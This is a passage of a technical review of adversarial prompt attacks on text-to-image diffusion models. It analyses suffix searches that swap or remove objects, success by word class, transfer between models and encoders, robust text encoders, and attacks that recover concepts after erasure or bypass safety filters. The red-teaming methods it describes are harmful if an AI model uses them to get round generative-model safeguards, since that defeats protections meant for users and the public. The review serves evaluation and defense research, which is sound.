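The two measures are better suited to choosing pairs for a test, or to checking whether two prompt sets are similarly difficult, than to predicting the result of a particular run. Suppose an evaluator predicts success for every run in the first group and failure for all the others. On HQ-Pairs, these predictions would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 74% for always predicting failure. On COCO-Pairs, they would be right about 74% of the time, compared with 81% for always predicting failure.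 They do worse on COCO-Pairs because even the most promising swaps there fail in most runs.

The correlations show the same pattern. Squaring a Pearson correlation gives the share of the variation in success rates that a straight line accounts for. The share is 0.3% for the perplexity difference, 8% for the BSR and 15% for the baseline distance difference. The BSR and the distance difference are nearly unrelated in HQ-Pairs. The BSR is high in 27 of the 50 directions with a negative distance difference and in 31 of the 50 with a positive one. A straight-line model with both measures would therefore account for roughly a quarter of the variation. Some of the rest is noise, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of each rate, and some arises because the two effects multiply. Causes that the study didn't measure could explain much of the remainder.

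HQ-Pairs also doesn't establish which of the two predictors is stronger. With 100 directions, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.09 to 0.45 for the BSR and 0.21 to 0.54 for the distance measure, ignoring the minus sign. These intervals overlap heavily, and they may be too narrow because the 100 directions come from only 50 pairs. The larger set is better evidence for giving priority to the BSR, which is also easier to interpret because its sign isn't uncertain. However, the BSR requires many images, while the distance measure requires none.

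### Evidence from later work

Few studies appear to have tested the asymmetry directly on other kinds of models. Shahgir and colleagues leave open whether it exists outside Stable Diffusion. They suggest that closed models such as Imagen and DALL·E might be immune because their architecture differs, or that the models' developers might have reduced the bias by selecting the training data carefully.

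*FameBias* (2024) indirectly supports the idea that the particular combination of objects matters. It studies a different kind of attack, which manipulates text vectors so that a prompt with an ordinary noun, such as "doctor", produces a picture of a chosen public figure. Attacks that used the nouns "doctor" and "judge" to target Barack Obama or Narendra Modi succeeded 100% of the time, whether the prompt asked for a photo, a portrait or an image. Across all its tests, success depended on the combination of noun, target and prompt template.

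These results don't test the asymmetry, because the attack only replaces a common noun with a famous person. The attack used the same two strength settings for every combination, so a combination that did poorly might have worked with other settings. The LLaVA models used as judges often couldn't determine whether the person was in the picture when the face was turned away, and this happened more with some prompt templates than others. Differences between combinations can therefore come from the judge, as in the object swaps.

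A stronger test would run both directions of HQ-Pairs on a current model and publish the success rate for each direction of every pair. Evaluators could then count how many of the 50 pairs succeed more often in the direction the distance measure favours. Averages of 0.40 and 0.12 could come from a moderate gap in most pairs or a large gap in a few. The measure would reliably predict the better direction only in the first case.

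## Word class, prompt length and wording

Every swap in HQ-Pairs and COCO-Pairs replaces one noun with another. In 2024, Shahariar and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on other word classes as well, for example trying to turn a white swan into a black one or two giraffes into six. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, their success rates ranged from 65% for nouns to 3% for adverbs.

### The experiment on six word classes

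Shahariar and colleagues used automatic taggers to find nouns, proper nouns, adjectives, verbs, numerals and adverbs in MS-COCO captions. For each class they picked 20 captions at random and built five target prompts per caption, each with one word changed, which gave 100 pairs per class and 600 in total. The replacement words came from sources such as antonyms and a language model's predictions for the missing word, and a filter removed synonyms. An annotator then checked all 600 targets and replaced the 97 that made little sense or described nothing visible.

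The search ran for 100 steps and produced ten-token suffixes, twice as long as those Shahgir and colleagues used. The suffix could contain the target word in the unrestricted setting, but not the word or any piece of it in the restricted one. The study used CLIP scores to identify matching images and applied a lenient rule that counted a pair as a success if any of five runs succeeded. The noun figure is therefore not comparable with the 26% that Shahgir's team found by counting every run.

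Two annotators also looked at seven images for each of 15 pairs per class. They noted whether at least four images matched the target prompt, and whether at least four matched the input prompt.

| Word class | ASR, unrestricted | ASR, restricted | Annotators: matches target (unrestricted) | Annotators: matches input (unrestricted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Proper noun | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
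| Adjective | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Verb | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Numeral | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Adverb | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Banning the target word lowers every success rate but leaves their order unchanged. The search can often find related words instead. In one attack under this ban that turned a white swan black, the suffix contained "ravens" and "crow".

Nouns are clearly easier to attack than verbs, numerals and adverbs, but some of the smaller gaps are uncertain. The two-point gap between verbs and numerals is too small to be meaningful with 100 pairs in each class. The 14-point gap between adjectives and verbs is also less certain than it looks, because the 100 pairs in each class come from only 20 captions. If the five targets for a caption always succeeded or failed together, that gap would be only about one standard error.

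Each word class also has its own captions, so a class may have a low attack success rate partly because its scenes are hard. A cleaner design would change different words in the same sentence, such as the adjective "white", the noun "swan" and the verb "swimming" in "A white swan swimming in a lake".

### How well the automatic scores match people's

Shahariar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.988 between ASR and the annotators' target ratings in the unrestricted setting. They calculated it from only six points, the averages in the table, and recalculating it gives the same figure. The correlation is good evidence that people and CLIP rank the word classes alike, but it does not show whether they agree on individual pairs. If CLIP accepted five of 15 adjective pairs and the annotators accepted five different ones, the averages would still match.

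A correlation also doesn't show differences in level. In all six classes the annotators' share is at least as high as the ASR, although they judged only seven images per pair, all from one run, while the ASR is based on five runs per pair. Either CLIP rejected many images that people accept, or the annotators saw the more successful runs. The paper doesn't explain how the images were chosen.

The CLIP rule may also be stricter for some word classes. The rule counts an image as a match if its score for the target prompt exceeds its score for the input prompt by at least 3.41, apparently on a scale where cosine similarity is multiplied by 100. "A cat looking happily" and "a cat looking angrily" are nearly identical, so CLIP will probably give any picture similar scores for both. If the second is the target, even a picture of a visibly angry cat might miss the threshold. The threshold appears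 to come from Shahgir and colleagues, who tuned a value of 0.0341 for one version of CLIP, but they used it in a different rule and only for nouns.

Models that compare images with text are known to handle verbs poorly. *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) tested several such models on more than 48,000 image–sentence pairs covering 421 verbs, and every model did worse on verbs than on subjects or objects. The low ASR for verbs could therefore be partly due to the judge's errors, but probably not entirely, since the annotators also found far fewer successes for verbs than for nouns.

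A second metric in the study, the semantic shift rate, is much less useful. With s for the CLIP score of an image and a prompt, it is

[s(attacked image, attack prompt) − s(original image, input prompt)] / [s(target image, target prompt) − s(original image, input prompt)].

The shift rate becomes erratic when the model draws the input and the target about equally well, because the two scores in its denominator nearly cancel. Adjectives have the highest shift rate in the unrestricted setting, 2.09, despite an ASR of 0.29. Across the six word classes, the shift rate correlates at −0.13 with the annotators' ratings, and Shahariar and colleagues sensibly rely on ASR instead.

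### Does the number of critical tokens explain the gaps?

The first cause Shahariar and colleagues propose is the number of critical tokens, the suffix tokens an attack needs to succeed. For each successful suffix, they replaced every combination of its ten tokens with a neutral end-of-text token, generated an image, and used the vision-language model BLIP to check whether it still matched the target. In the unrestricted setting, successful suffixes averaged 7.8 critical tokens for nouns, 7.9 for adjectives, 8.2 for proper nouns and verbs, 8.6 for numerals and 9.0 for adverbs. They conclude that some classes are harder because the search has to get more tokens right.

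The average number of tokens varies little compared with ASR. In the restricted setting, it rises only from 8.9 for nouns to 9.2 for numerals, while ASR falls from 0.51 to 0.11. The number of tokens alone can't explain why verbs are hard, because unrestricted verb attacks needed fewer tokens than restricted noun attacks (8.2 versus 8.9) but succeeded for fewer pairs (15% versus 51%).

The counts also come only from successful attacks, which for adverbs means three in the unrestricted setting and one in the restricted setting. And a high count could be a result of difficulty rather than a cause of it. If a target is hard to reach, the few attacks that succeed may only just succeed, so losing almost any token breaks them.

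It is unclear what the number of critical tokens measures. The paper's literal definition is the smallest set of tokens whose removal makes the attack fail. If that set has eight tokens, the attack would survive the loss of any seven, which is a sign of robustness. But when Shahariar and colleagues removed the critical tokens in all possible combinations, the average success rate for nouns dropped to 0.195. Under the literal definition, nearly all of those combinations should have left the attack working. The figures make more sense if about eight of the ten tokens have to stay for the attack to work.

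### Does blending explain them?

The second proposed cause is content fusion, the ease with which the old and new contents blend in one image. Trying to turn a car into a motorcycle often produces both, and trying to turn a white swan black can produce a swan that is partly white and partly black. But a person can't easily stand and lie down at once, or run both quickly and slowly. Shahariar and colleagues suggest that word classes that blend easily are easier to attack.

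The evidence for this consists of examples, with no rates. It is also unclear why blending would raise the ASR, because a successful replacement requires the original object to disappear. A picture with both a car and a motorcycle should count as a failure, and the CLIP rule will tend to reject it because it fits both captions. Easy blending could therefore lower the rate for nouns. It might still help indirectly, if a slightly better suffix can turn a blended image into a full replacement.

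The annotators' ratings show no sign that blends were common. For nouns, the shares of pairs that match the target and the input add up to exactly 1 in both settings, as they would if every pair matched only one caption. If blends were common, annotators would often have accepted both captions or neither. But pairs that matched both could have cancelled out pairs that matched neither, so the totals don't rule out frequent blends. Labelling every image as input, target, both or neither would show how common they were.

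In an appendix, Shahariar and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the search struggles when the input and target prompts are too close together. Their two-dimensional plot of the text vectors shows the two prompts clearly apart for nouns, proper nouns and adjectives, and close together for the other three classes. The explanation is plausible, because the search rewards a suffix for being closer to the target than to the input, and two nearly identical prompts leave little room for such a difference. But the plot was made with t-SNE, which doesn't preserve distances faithfully. The cosine similarity between each input and target would be a better test, and an evaluator could check whether it predicts success both within and between word classes.

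Some words may also be harder to target because they need another word to attach to. When Shahariar and colleagues encoded the caption and suffix separately and then joined the vectors, the image still matched the target for all successful attacks in every word class. One suffix also turned a plane, a car and a bird into a motorcycle. A successful suffix thus behaves like a second description added to the caption. "Motorcycle" makes sense by itself in such a description, but "six" and "slowly" do not. If this is why such words are harder to target, appending "six giraffes" should work noticeably better than appending "six".

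### Why did earlier colour swaps fail?

An ASR of 0.29 for adjectives seems to conflict with the results of Shahgir and colleagues, whose attempts to change a red car on a city road to a blue one all failed on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They also list white and black swans on a lake among the difficult cases, but Shahariar and colleagues show a successful attack that changes white swans to black.

Adjectives are a mixed class, which is part of the answer. Shahgir and colleagues found high success rates in at least one direction for swaps between a sapling and a towering tree, and between a roaring and a sleeping lion. These swaps change an object's shape or posture. The 2024 paper's examples include colour swaps and a swap between a curly and a bushy dog, but it gives no separate rate for colours. That rate could be well below 0.29.

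The way success is counted also affects the comparison. If every adjective pair had the same chance of success in each run, a 29% chance of at least one success in five runs would correspond to about 7% per run. A pair would then fail all ten runs, the number used in Shahgir and colleagues' main experiment, about half the time. Complete failure on a few colour pairs is therefore compatible with the later result.

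The studies also used different versions of Stable Diffusion, with different text encoders, suffix lengths and judges. A blend may be easier to count as a success under the CLIP rule, which only requires a large enough gap between two scores, than under a judge that decides whether a caption fits. Shahariar and colleagues show several such blends of cup colours. Running the same colour pairs on both models, with one judge and one suffix length, would show which difference matters.

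Real words seem to be necessary for the attack to succeed. When Shahariar and colleagues limited the suffix to keyboard symbols and single characters, even 50 of these characters did not change the color of a purple cup.

### Resistant to attack, or hard to draw at all?

Shahariar and colleagues describe verbs, numerals and adverbs as more resilient, but they did not measure the BSR, so the model may be unable to draw some of the targets.

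Stable Diffusion's unreliable counting probably explains much of the result for numerals. The study's appendix shows that the model may draw three, four or more than five birds when asked for five. After the attacks, the annotators matched only 20% of numeral pairs to the input and 13% to the target, so in most cases the model drew neither the old number nor the new one. In the other five classes, the two shares add up to 100%.

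If the model draws the requested number in 20% of images, a direct request would produce at least four correct images out of seven about 3% of the time, and at least one of five such runs would succeed about 16% of the time. The attack's ASR of 0.13 would then be almost as high as the success rate of direct requests. If the BSR were 90% instead, the same ASR would be strong evidence of resistance.

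Newer models still count badly. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) found that all the diffusion models it tested produced wrong numbers of objects, that accuracy fell as the number rose, and that rewording the prompt generally didn't help. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) scored nine systems on counts from 1 to 100. The score is roughly 1 minus the relative error, so four birds instead of five would score 0.8. For one kind of object and counts up to 25, the open model FLUX.2 [dev] scored 0.56, and the best commercial system scored below 0.75. These scores probably understate performance on ordinary requests for two or six objects, because the range includes much larger numbers and half the prompts specify flaws such as blurring or overlapping objects. Still, anyone who repeats the numeral attacks on a current model needs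 to measure the BSR first.

The evidence for verbs points more towards genuine resistance. The annotators matched 73% of verb pairs to the input, so the original action usually survived the attack. But the model may draw the original action well and the target action badly. *SHYI* (2025), which aims to improve how Stable Diffusion depicts actions, found that its results depended heavily on whether the model interpreted the verb correctly. When the prompt described a dog carrying a stick, the model drew dogs holding sticks in their paws, as people would. When the prompt described a robot painting a canvas, it apparently treated "painting" as a noun. *FineGRAIN* (2025) also includes actions and movement among the 27 kinds of failure it illustrates across six models.

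Many adverb swaps are unsuitable for the test. Shahariar and colleagues show that a bench "beautifully shaded by a tree" and one "partly shaded by a tree" look much the same, so an attack has nothing visible to replace. Adverbs of emotion, such as "happily" and "angrily", are better candidates. An evaluator can infer little from the 3% about adverbs that do change the picture.

### Prompt length

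The best-known figures on prompt length come from Du and colleagues in 2023, who tested their object-removal attack on one short and one long prompt for each of 1,000 object classes. The short prompts were "A photo of" plus the class name. ChatGPT wrote the long prompts, which were descriptions of up to 77 tokens, and people checked that each contained the class name. The attack could change or add other words but had to keep the class name.

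| Prompt | Changes | Success rate | Text similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Random | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | Optimised | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | Random | 41.4% | 0.94 |
| Long | Optimised | 81.2% | 0.84 |
| Long | Optimised, without limits on wording | 91.3% | 0.37 |

Long prompts seem to protect the object, especially against random changes, whose success rate drops from 79.2% to 41.4%. That drop combines the effects of a longer prompt and a smaller change, since the similarity scores show that the random changes altered much less of the long prompts. Du and colleagues suggest the smaller change as a reason for the lower success rate.

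The last row shows the same pattern for the optimised attack, which normally has to keep the prompt fluent and close to its original meaning. Without those limits, it succeeded on 91.3% of long prompts, about the same as on short prompts with the limits in place. Much of the protection may therefore depend on how far the attacker is willing to depart from the original text.

Attack success depends on which words are changed as well as on how much the prompt changes. On long prompts, the optimised attack succeeded 68.7% of the time after only 50 search steps, even though its similarity of 0.97 was higher than that of the random changes. A long description identifies the object in many ways. The one for clogs, for example, mentions a thick, rigid sole, wood and Dutch culture. An optimised attack can find the word that matters, which a random change will often miss.

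Du and colleagues give no failure rate for the unaltered prompts, so the table doesn't show how many objects the model or the classifier would have missed anyway. Their method tests 100 candidate prompts per class, and the paper doesn't specify whether one success among them is enough to count as a successful attack. If it is, resampling the original prompt 100 times could produce some of the reported successes.

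An evaluator could isolate the effect of length by keeping the object and scene fixed, lengthening the prompt with neutral details, and replacing the same number of words at each length. A second test could replace the same proportion of words instead. Both tests would need as many images from the unaltered prompts as from the altered ones.

### Wording that makes objects disappear

Du and colleagues looked through their successful attacks and described four patterns. One is that some objects form faster than others during denoising, as with the peafowl that displaced the mountain. They measured this speed by how quickly the unfinished image comes to resemble the final one:

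speed at step t ≈ SSIM(image at t, final image) − SSIM(image one step earlier, final image),

where SSIM is a standard measure of structural similarity. A thousand images of various classes, all started from the same noise, formed at very different speeds, and a second similarity measure gave the same result. This establishes that speeds vary, but not that the faster object usually displaces the slower one, as they propose. For that, someone would have to measure the speeds of many pairs separately and then predict which object survives in a joint prompt.

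Objects with similar outlines can also blend. The prompt "a photo of a silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. An intervention by Du and colleagues supports the outline explanation. They started with a prompt for the salmon alone, switched to one for the feather after about eight of 50 steps, and got nearly the same salmon-shaped feather. When they switched to a magician instead, no magician appeared. The early outline evidently limits what the model can draw afterwards. Blending thus depends on the particular objects, which is a reason to doubt that word class alone explains it.

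Word position can also matter, though the evidence is thinner. Replacing "footwear" with "pistol" in the description of clogs produced a pistol, while replacing the later word "Dutch" instead still produced clogs. This difference may have nothing to do with position, because "footwear" identifies what kind of thing a clog is and "Dutch" only adds an association. Du and colleagues ran a better test by listing a cat, a pistol and clogs in all six possible orders, and found that the order affected the image. The pattern they formulate is only that both outcomes occur for some words, so it can't predict which position will be vulnerable in a new prompt.

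The remaining pattern, ambiguous words, makes successes harder to count. "A photo of a bat" produced the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" produced a stick-like object, which the model's attention map linked to the word "bat". Du and colleagues generated 100 images for each of three prompts, naming a bat, a baseball bat, and a bat and a ball. In a plot of CLIP vectors, the "bat and ball" images spread across both the animal and baseball bat regions. Similarly, adding "traitor" to a prompt for a warthog produced something like a military vehicle or aircraft.

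When an altered prompt containing "bat" produces an image of a baseball bat and ball, a classifier that expects the animal counts this as a successful removal. A user who typed that prompt would probably be satisfied with the image, so the model has arguably followed the prompt. Evaluators can avoid these false successes by dropping ambiguous nouns from the prompt set, or by fixing the meaning in the original prompt with a phrase the attack can't change, such as "a bat, the flying mammal". If they keep ambiguous nouns because real users type them, they should report those cases separately and have people check whether the image fits the altered prompt.

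## Comparing models and text encoders

If the same prompts give a different success rate on a second model, the cause could be the text encoder, the training data, the model's ability to draw the target, the generation settings or safety training. Two released models usually differ in several of these at once. These comparisons would isolate each one:

| Property | What to change | What to keep the same |
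|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | The encoder, either with a denoising network trained for it or fine-tuned to fit the existing one | Training images, denoising design, settings |
| Training data | The images and captions | Architecture, size and amount of training |
| Ability to draw the target | The BSR, by comparing easy and hard targets | Model, attack and type of scene |
| Guidance and sampling | Guidance scale, sampler or number of steps | Model, altered prompts and seeds |
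| Safety training | Whether the model has had it | Original model, goals, attack budget and judge |

The generation settings are the easiest factor to test. Shahgir and colleagues search for suffixes without running the image generator, so an evaluator can find the suffixes once and then generate images from them at several guidance scales. Shahariar and colleagues used a guidance scale of 7.5 and 50 steps. Repeating their test on another model with that model's default settings changes both the model and the settings.

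### The object swaps on two versions of Stable Diffusion

Shahgir and colleagues repeated their object swaps on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The average ASR on HQ-Pairs was 21.8%, compared with 26.4% on version 2.1. The four groups, defined by the target's BSR and the baseline distance difference, show much the same pattern on both:

| BSR of the target | Baseline distance difference | 1.4: number | 1.4: ASR | 2.1: number | 2.1: ASR |
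|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Negative | 19 | 0.553 | 27 | 0.600 |
| High | Positive | 24 | 0.250 | 31 | 0.171 |
| Low | Negative | 31 | 0.119 | 23 | 0.174 |
| Low | Positive | 26 | 0.062 | 19 | 0.047 |

Version 1.4 reliably draws 43 of the 100 targets, and version 2.1 draws 58. This difference is enough to explain the gap in ASR. If version 2.1 had the same group sizes as version 1.4, its average would be

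(19 · 0.600 + 24 · 0.171 + 31 · 0.174 + 26 · 0.047) / 100 = 0.221,

which is almost the 0.218 measured on version 1.4. The groups are small, so the match is probably closer than it would be in a larger test. But the data gives no sign that version 2.1 is more vulnerable for any reason other than drawing more of the targets.

The gap of 4.6 points may also be partly noise. If each model had 1,000 independent runs, the standard error of the difference would be 1.9 points. The actual standard error is probably larger, because the runs cover only 100 directions. Comparing the two models direction by direction would be a better test, but the paper gives only group averages for version 1.4.

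### Why suffixes fail on another model

A direct search for suffixes succeeds about as often on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as on 2.1, but suffixes found on one version did not work on the other. Failure to transfer is therefore poor evidence that a model resists attack. Neither set of suffixes worked on DALL·E 3, but there is no direct search on that model to compare with. A hosted service may also rewrite a prompt, including the suffix, before the model receives it.

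Shahgir and colleagues don't say how many suffixes they tried to transfer. If they tried all 264 or so that succeeded on version 2.1 and none worked on version 1.4, the true transfer rate is probably below about 1%. If they tried only ten and none worked, it could be as high as 26%.

They infer that training data is probably the main cause, because the two text encoders have the same architecture and parameter count. The published configurations contradict that premise. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, has the settings for version 1.4's encoder and a file copied from version 2.1-base, the model Shahgir and colleagues attacked.

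| Text encoder | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1-base |
|---|---|---|
| Name | CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
| Layers | 12 | 23 |
| Width (numbers per token) | 768 | 1,024 |
| Attention heads | 12 | 16 |
| Numbers per prompt | 59,136 | 78,848 |
| Approximate parameters | 123 million | 340 million |

The parameter counts follow from the other settings. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so the smaller encoder's layers have about 85 million and the larger one's about 289 million. Most of the remaining parameters are in the table that assigns a vector to each of the 49,408 vocabulary tokens. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) lists the same widths, with 12 and 24 text layers. Including their image encoders, the two CLIP models have 428 million and 986 million parameters.

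Stable Diffusion 2.1 lists 23 text encoder layers, while the full OpenCLIP encoder has 24. A user asks why in *Question in the Text encoder setting*, a discussion on Hugging Face, and the only answer is a guess. With either count, the encoder has about twice as many layers as the one in version 1.4.

Both encoders are CLIP transformers, but they differ in depth and width, and the second has nearly three times as many parameters. Training data could still be the main reason the suffixes don't transfer, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of size. The image generators differ too. According to Microsoft Azure's *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 1*, a catalogue page for the model, the developers of version 2.1 used a strict filter to remove unsafe images from the training data. The filter should matter little for images of horses and swans, but it could lower the BSR for prohibited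 content and make version 2.1 look more resistant to attacks meant to produce it.

A better test of the effect of training data would use two encoders of the same shape. OpenCLIP also has a ViT-L/14, whose text encoder has 12 layers and a width of 768, like the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4. An evaluator could find suffixes on one encoder and, without needing any images, measure how far they move the input sentence's vector towards the target's on the other. If the suffixes moved the vector much less on the second encoder, training would be the likely cause, since the encoders are the same size.

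The test might still understate the effect of data. *Reproducible Scaling Laws* (2023) explains in its supplement that the public LAION datasets used for OpenCLIP contain web data filtered with an OpenAI CLIP model. Encoders trained on them may therefore resemble OpenAI's more than encoders trained on unrelated data would.

### Transfer between prompts

A suffix can also transfer from one prompt to another on the same model. Shahariar and colleagues found that, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a suffix which turned a cup of one colour blue also worked on cups of other colours. Another suffix put a Halloween hat on a dog whether the prompt specified a Santa, floppy or cowboy hat.

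They call the suffixes universally transferable, but this claim is much stronger than their evidence. Their figure shows four suffixes with three prompts each, and those prompts differ by a single word. They give no transfer rate. The examples show that a suffix can work for several original objects in one scene, but not how often it would work in a different scene.

In the same study, suffixes from version 1.5 worked on version 1.4 but not on version 2.1. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 share a text encoder, so a given prompt produces the same text vectors in both. A suffix therefore transfers if version 1.4's denoising network responds to those vectors in much the same way as version 1.5's. This result fits the idea that the encoder determines whether a suffix transfers, but versions 1.4 and 1.5 are also alike in other ways, and the study again gives only examples.

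Evaluators should report transfer between prompts separately from transfer between models. The first keeps the model fixed and tests prompts the search never used, while the second keeps the prompts fixed and changes only the model. In both cases, the clearest rate is the share of originally successful suffixes that also work in the new setting. Strong transfer between prompts saves work for an attacker who has the text encoder, but an attacker who can't inspect the model needs transfer between models.

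### Replacing only the text encoder

Replacing a text encoder normally requires retraining the denoising network, which has learned to read the old encoder's vectors. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, avoided this by fine-tuning CLIP to give nearly the same output as before, even when a character in the sentence changes. Their training objective was

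minimise over θ: Σᵢ max ‖f(Sᵢ) − f_θ(S′ᵢ)‖²,

where f is the original encoder, f_θ is the new one, Sᵢ is a sentence, and the maximum is over altered versions S′ᵢ. In words, the new encoder's output for the worst typo should stay close to the old encoder's output for the correct sentence. The new encoder, called LEAF, then fits into Stable Diffusion 1.5 with no other changes.

They attacked each encoder separately by changing up to four characters per caption, choosing changes that moved the encoder's output as far as possible. The changes could not create new English words, because without that rule the search turned "bear" into "beer", and a picture of beer is then a correct response. The table gives the CLIP score between the original caption and the image, with the share of images that triggered a filter for unsafe content in brackets. SafeCLIP is an encoder that other researchers had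 trained to avoid such content.

| Characters changed | Original CLIP | SafeCLIP | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 (0.64%) | 30.96 (0.44%) | 31.00 (0.46%) |
| 1 | 27.53 (0.96%) | 27.43 (0.48%) | 27.96 (0.50%) |
| 2 | 22.96 (2.16%) | 23.75 (1.08%) | 25.23 (0.62%) |
| 4 | 17.42 (2.70%) | 17.94 (1.56%) | 20.25 (1.44%) |

Changing two characters lowers the score by 8.5 points with the original encoder and by 5.8 with LEAF. The denoising network is the same in both cases, so the encoder must be responsible for the difference. This is good evidence that changing the encoder alone can prevent about a third of the drop in score from this attack.

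The text vectors improved more than the images did. After two changes to the caption, the cosine similarity between the original and altered captions was 0.33 with the original encoder and 0.73 with LEAF. The images may have improved less because the denoising network reads a vector for each of the 77 positions, while the similarity compares only one vector per caption. An evaluator who measured only that single vector could overestimate how much a new encoder helps.

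In the bracketed figures, SafeCLIP, which was trained for safety, roughly halves the share of flagged images under attack. LEAF does about as well or better, although it was trained to withstand typos rather than to avoid unsafe content. Many of the flagged images could be false positives, because the captions are ordinary and the rates are low.

CLIP scores also don't give an ASR, and this attack has no replacement target. A natural next step would be to run HQ-Pairs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each encoder. The suffix search would have to be repeated for each one, since a suffix tuned to the original encoder might fail on LEAF only because it doesn't transfer.

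A larger encoder is not necessarily more robust. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also used CLIP models to classify news texts. A one-character attack lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7% for ViT-L/14 and from 71.1% to 37.6% for the larger OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. The two models also differ in training data, so the result doesn't show that size makes an encoder weaker.

### T5 encoders and transformer denoisers

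*MMDT* (2025), a benchmark for models that combine text and images, tests whether attacks transfer to newer designs. It altered prompts to attack Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenDalle, then tried them on seven other models. The prompts asked for harmless objects, attributes such as the colour of a bus, or two objects in a given position. The table shows how often the image matched the original request, first without an attack and then with one.

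| Model | Object | Attribute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 80.8% → 77.0% | 94.2% → 55.7% | 31.8% → 26.0% |
| DALL·E 3 | 90.0% → 85.0% | 98.8% → 58.6% | 65.3% → 51.2% |
| Dreamlike | 86.0% → 75.4% | 98.0% → 63.0% | 31.1% → 26.7% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 92.6% → 81.5% | 97.6% → 61.5% | 33.8% → 20.6% |
| Openjourney | 90.7% → 75.3% | 97.5% → 58.6% | 28.6% → 24.2% |
| SDXL | 88.1% → 74.2% | 99.7% → 68.4% | 44.3% → 35.2% |
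| Flux | 93.4% → 86.0% | 98.2% → 70.2% | 56.1% → 44.2% |

DeepFloyd IF encodes prompts with T5, a language model trained on text alone. Flux uses T5 together with CLIP, and its denoising network is a transformer instead of the U-Net in the older Stable Diffusion models. Flux loses less accuracy on objects than SDXL, but DALL·E 2 loses less than either, so the newer design doesn't explain the ranking. The models also differ in size, training data and ability to draw what the user requests.

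The prompts came from attacks on models with CLIP encoders, yet DeepFloyd IF loses about as much accuracy as most of the others, so some of the damage doesn't depend on sharing a CLIP encoder. This is compatible with the failed transfer of the object swaps, because *MMDT* measures whether the image still shows the original content, which is closer to measuring removal than replacement. Some of its prompts contain only typos, which could confuse any encoder. A control with random suffixes of the same length would show how much of the remaining damage comes from the search.

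The overall averages in *MMDT* also need care. *MMDT* concludes that prompts built on OpenDalle transfer best, partly because DALL·E 2 is only 36.3% accurate on them, compared with 57.4% on prompts built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. But within each of the three tasks, DALL·E 2's accuracy on the two sets differs by less than two points. Almost all of the 21-point gap comes from the mix of tasks. The averages imply that position prompts, the hardest kind even without an attack, make up about 73% of the OpenDalle set and about 22% of the Stable Diffusion set.

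They also call DALL·E 3 more robust than DALL·E 2, because its overall accuracy under attack is 61.4%, compared with 46.7%. Without an attack, the figures are 80.8% and 61.3%, so each model loses about 24% of its original accuracy. On this measure, DALL·E 3 is better at drawing what the prompt asks for but no more resistant to the attack. A capable model can therefore look robust when an evaluator counts images that still show the original content, and vulnerable when an evaluator counts images that show the attacker's replacement, as Stable Diffusion 2.1 did next to version 1.4.

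To isolate the effect of T5, researchers could train the same denoising network once with CLIP and once with T5, on the same images. Comparing Stable Diffusion 3 with and without T5 would take less compute, because the model has several encoders and can generate images with T5 switched off. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) compares the encoders in that model, but for backdoors, which an attacker plants by fine-tuning an encoder so that a trigger in the prompt changes the image. Its results may not apply to attacks that add a suffix to the prompt.

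Some attacks do not work mainly through the encoder. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) reports that its black-box method can also affect the diffusion process. If so, a stronger encoder would protect less against that method than against the suffix search of Shahgir and colleagues.

Autoregressive generators, which produce an image piece by piece as a language model produces text, are harder to compare fairly with diffusion models. If one network both processes the prompt and generates the image, the search has no separate text encoder to target. A fair comparison then requires an attack that works the same way on both models, such as one that uses only prompts and the resulting images.

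### Models trained to forget a concept

Concept erasure changes a model so that it no longer generates a chosen object, style or kind of content. The original and altered models are well matched for comparison because they share an architecture and most of their training. An evaluator needs at least the success rates of direct requests and of attacks, each measured before and after erasure.

Erasure is meant to lower the BSR, so the evaluator should choose targets that the original model draws reliably. Suppose direct requests for a horse succeed 90% of the time before erasure and 5% afterwards, while an attack on the altered model succeeds 45% of the time. From the direct requests alone, the evaluator would conclude that erasure had almost completely removed the model's ability to draw horses, but the attack restores half of the original success rate.

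The evaluator should also run a new attack on the altered model. Reusing a fixed set of prompts only shows whether existing attacks still work, and the change may have stopped those prompts from working without removing the concept. The low success rates that *TEA* reported after erasing nudity come from fixed sets, so they are weak evidence that the altered model would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

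*Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* reported rates of 37% to 39% against ESD, another erasure method, but with different attacks, prompts and judges. Ranking ESD against the method in *TEA* would require applying both to the same original model and attacking each version with the same budget. The evaluator should also check that both versions still draw related things, such as zebras after the removal of horses, because a model that can no longer draw animals would also have a low ASR.

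## Comparing attack algorithms and their budgets

An attack algorithm combines an objective, which scores candidate prompts, with a search method, which proposes new ones. Its success rate also depends on how many tokens it may change, which words it may use, and its budget of steps, images or queries (prompts sent to the image generator). Published comparisons usually change several of these at once, so a higher success rate can come from a better algorithm, looser limits or a larger budget.

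### How the search scores a prompt

For the object swaps, Shahgir and colleagues score a candidate prompt x by

score(x) = w₁ · cos(target, x) − w₂ · cos(input, x),

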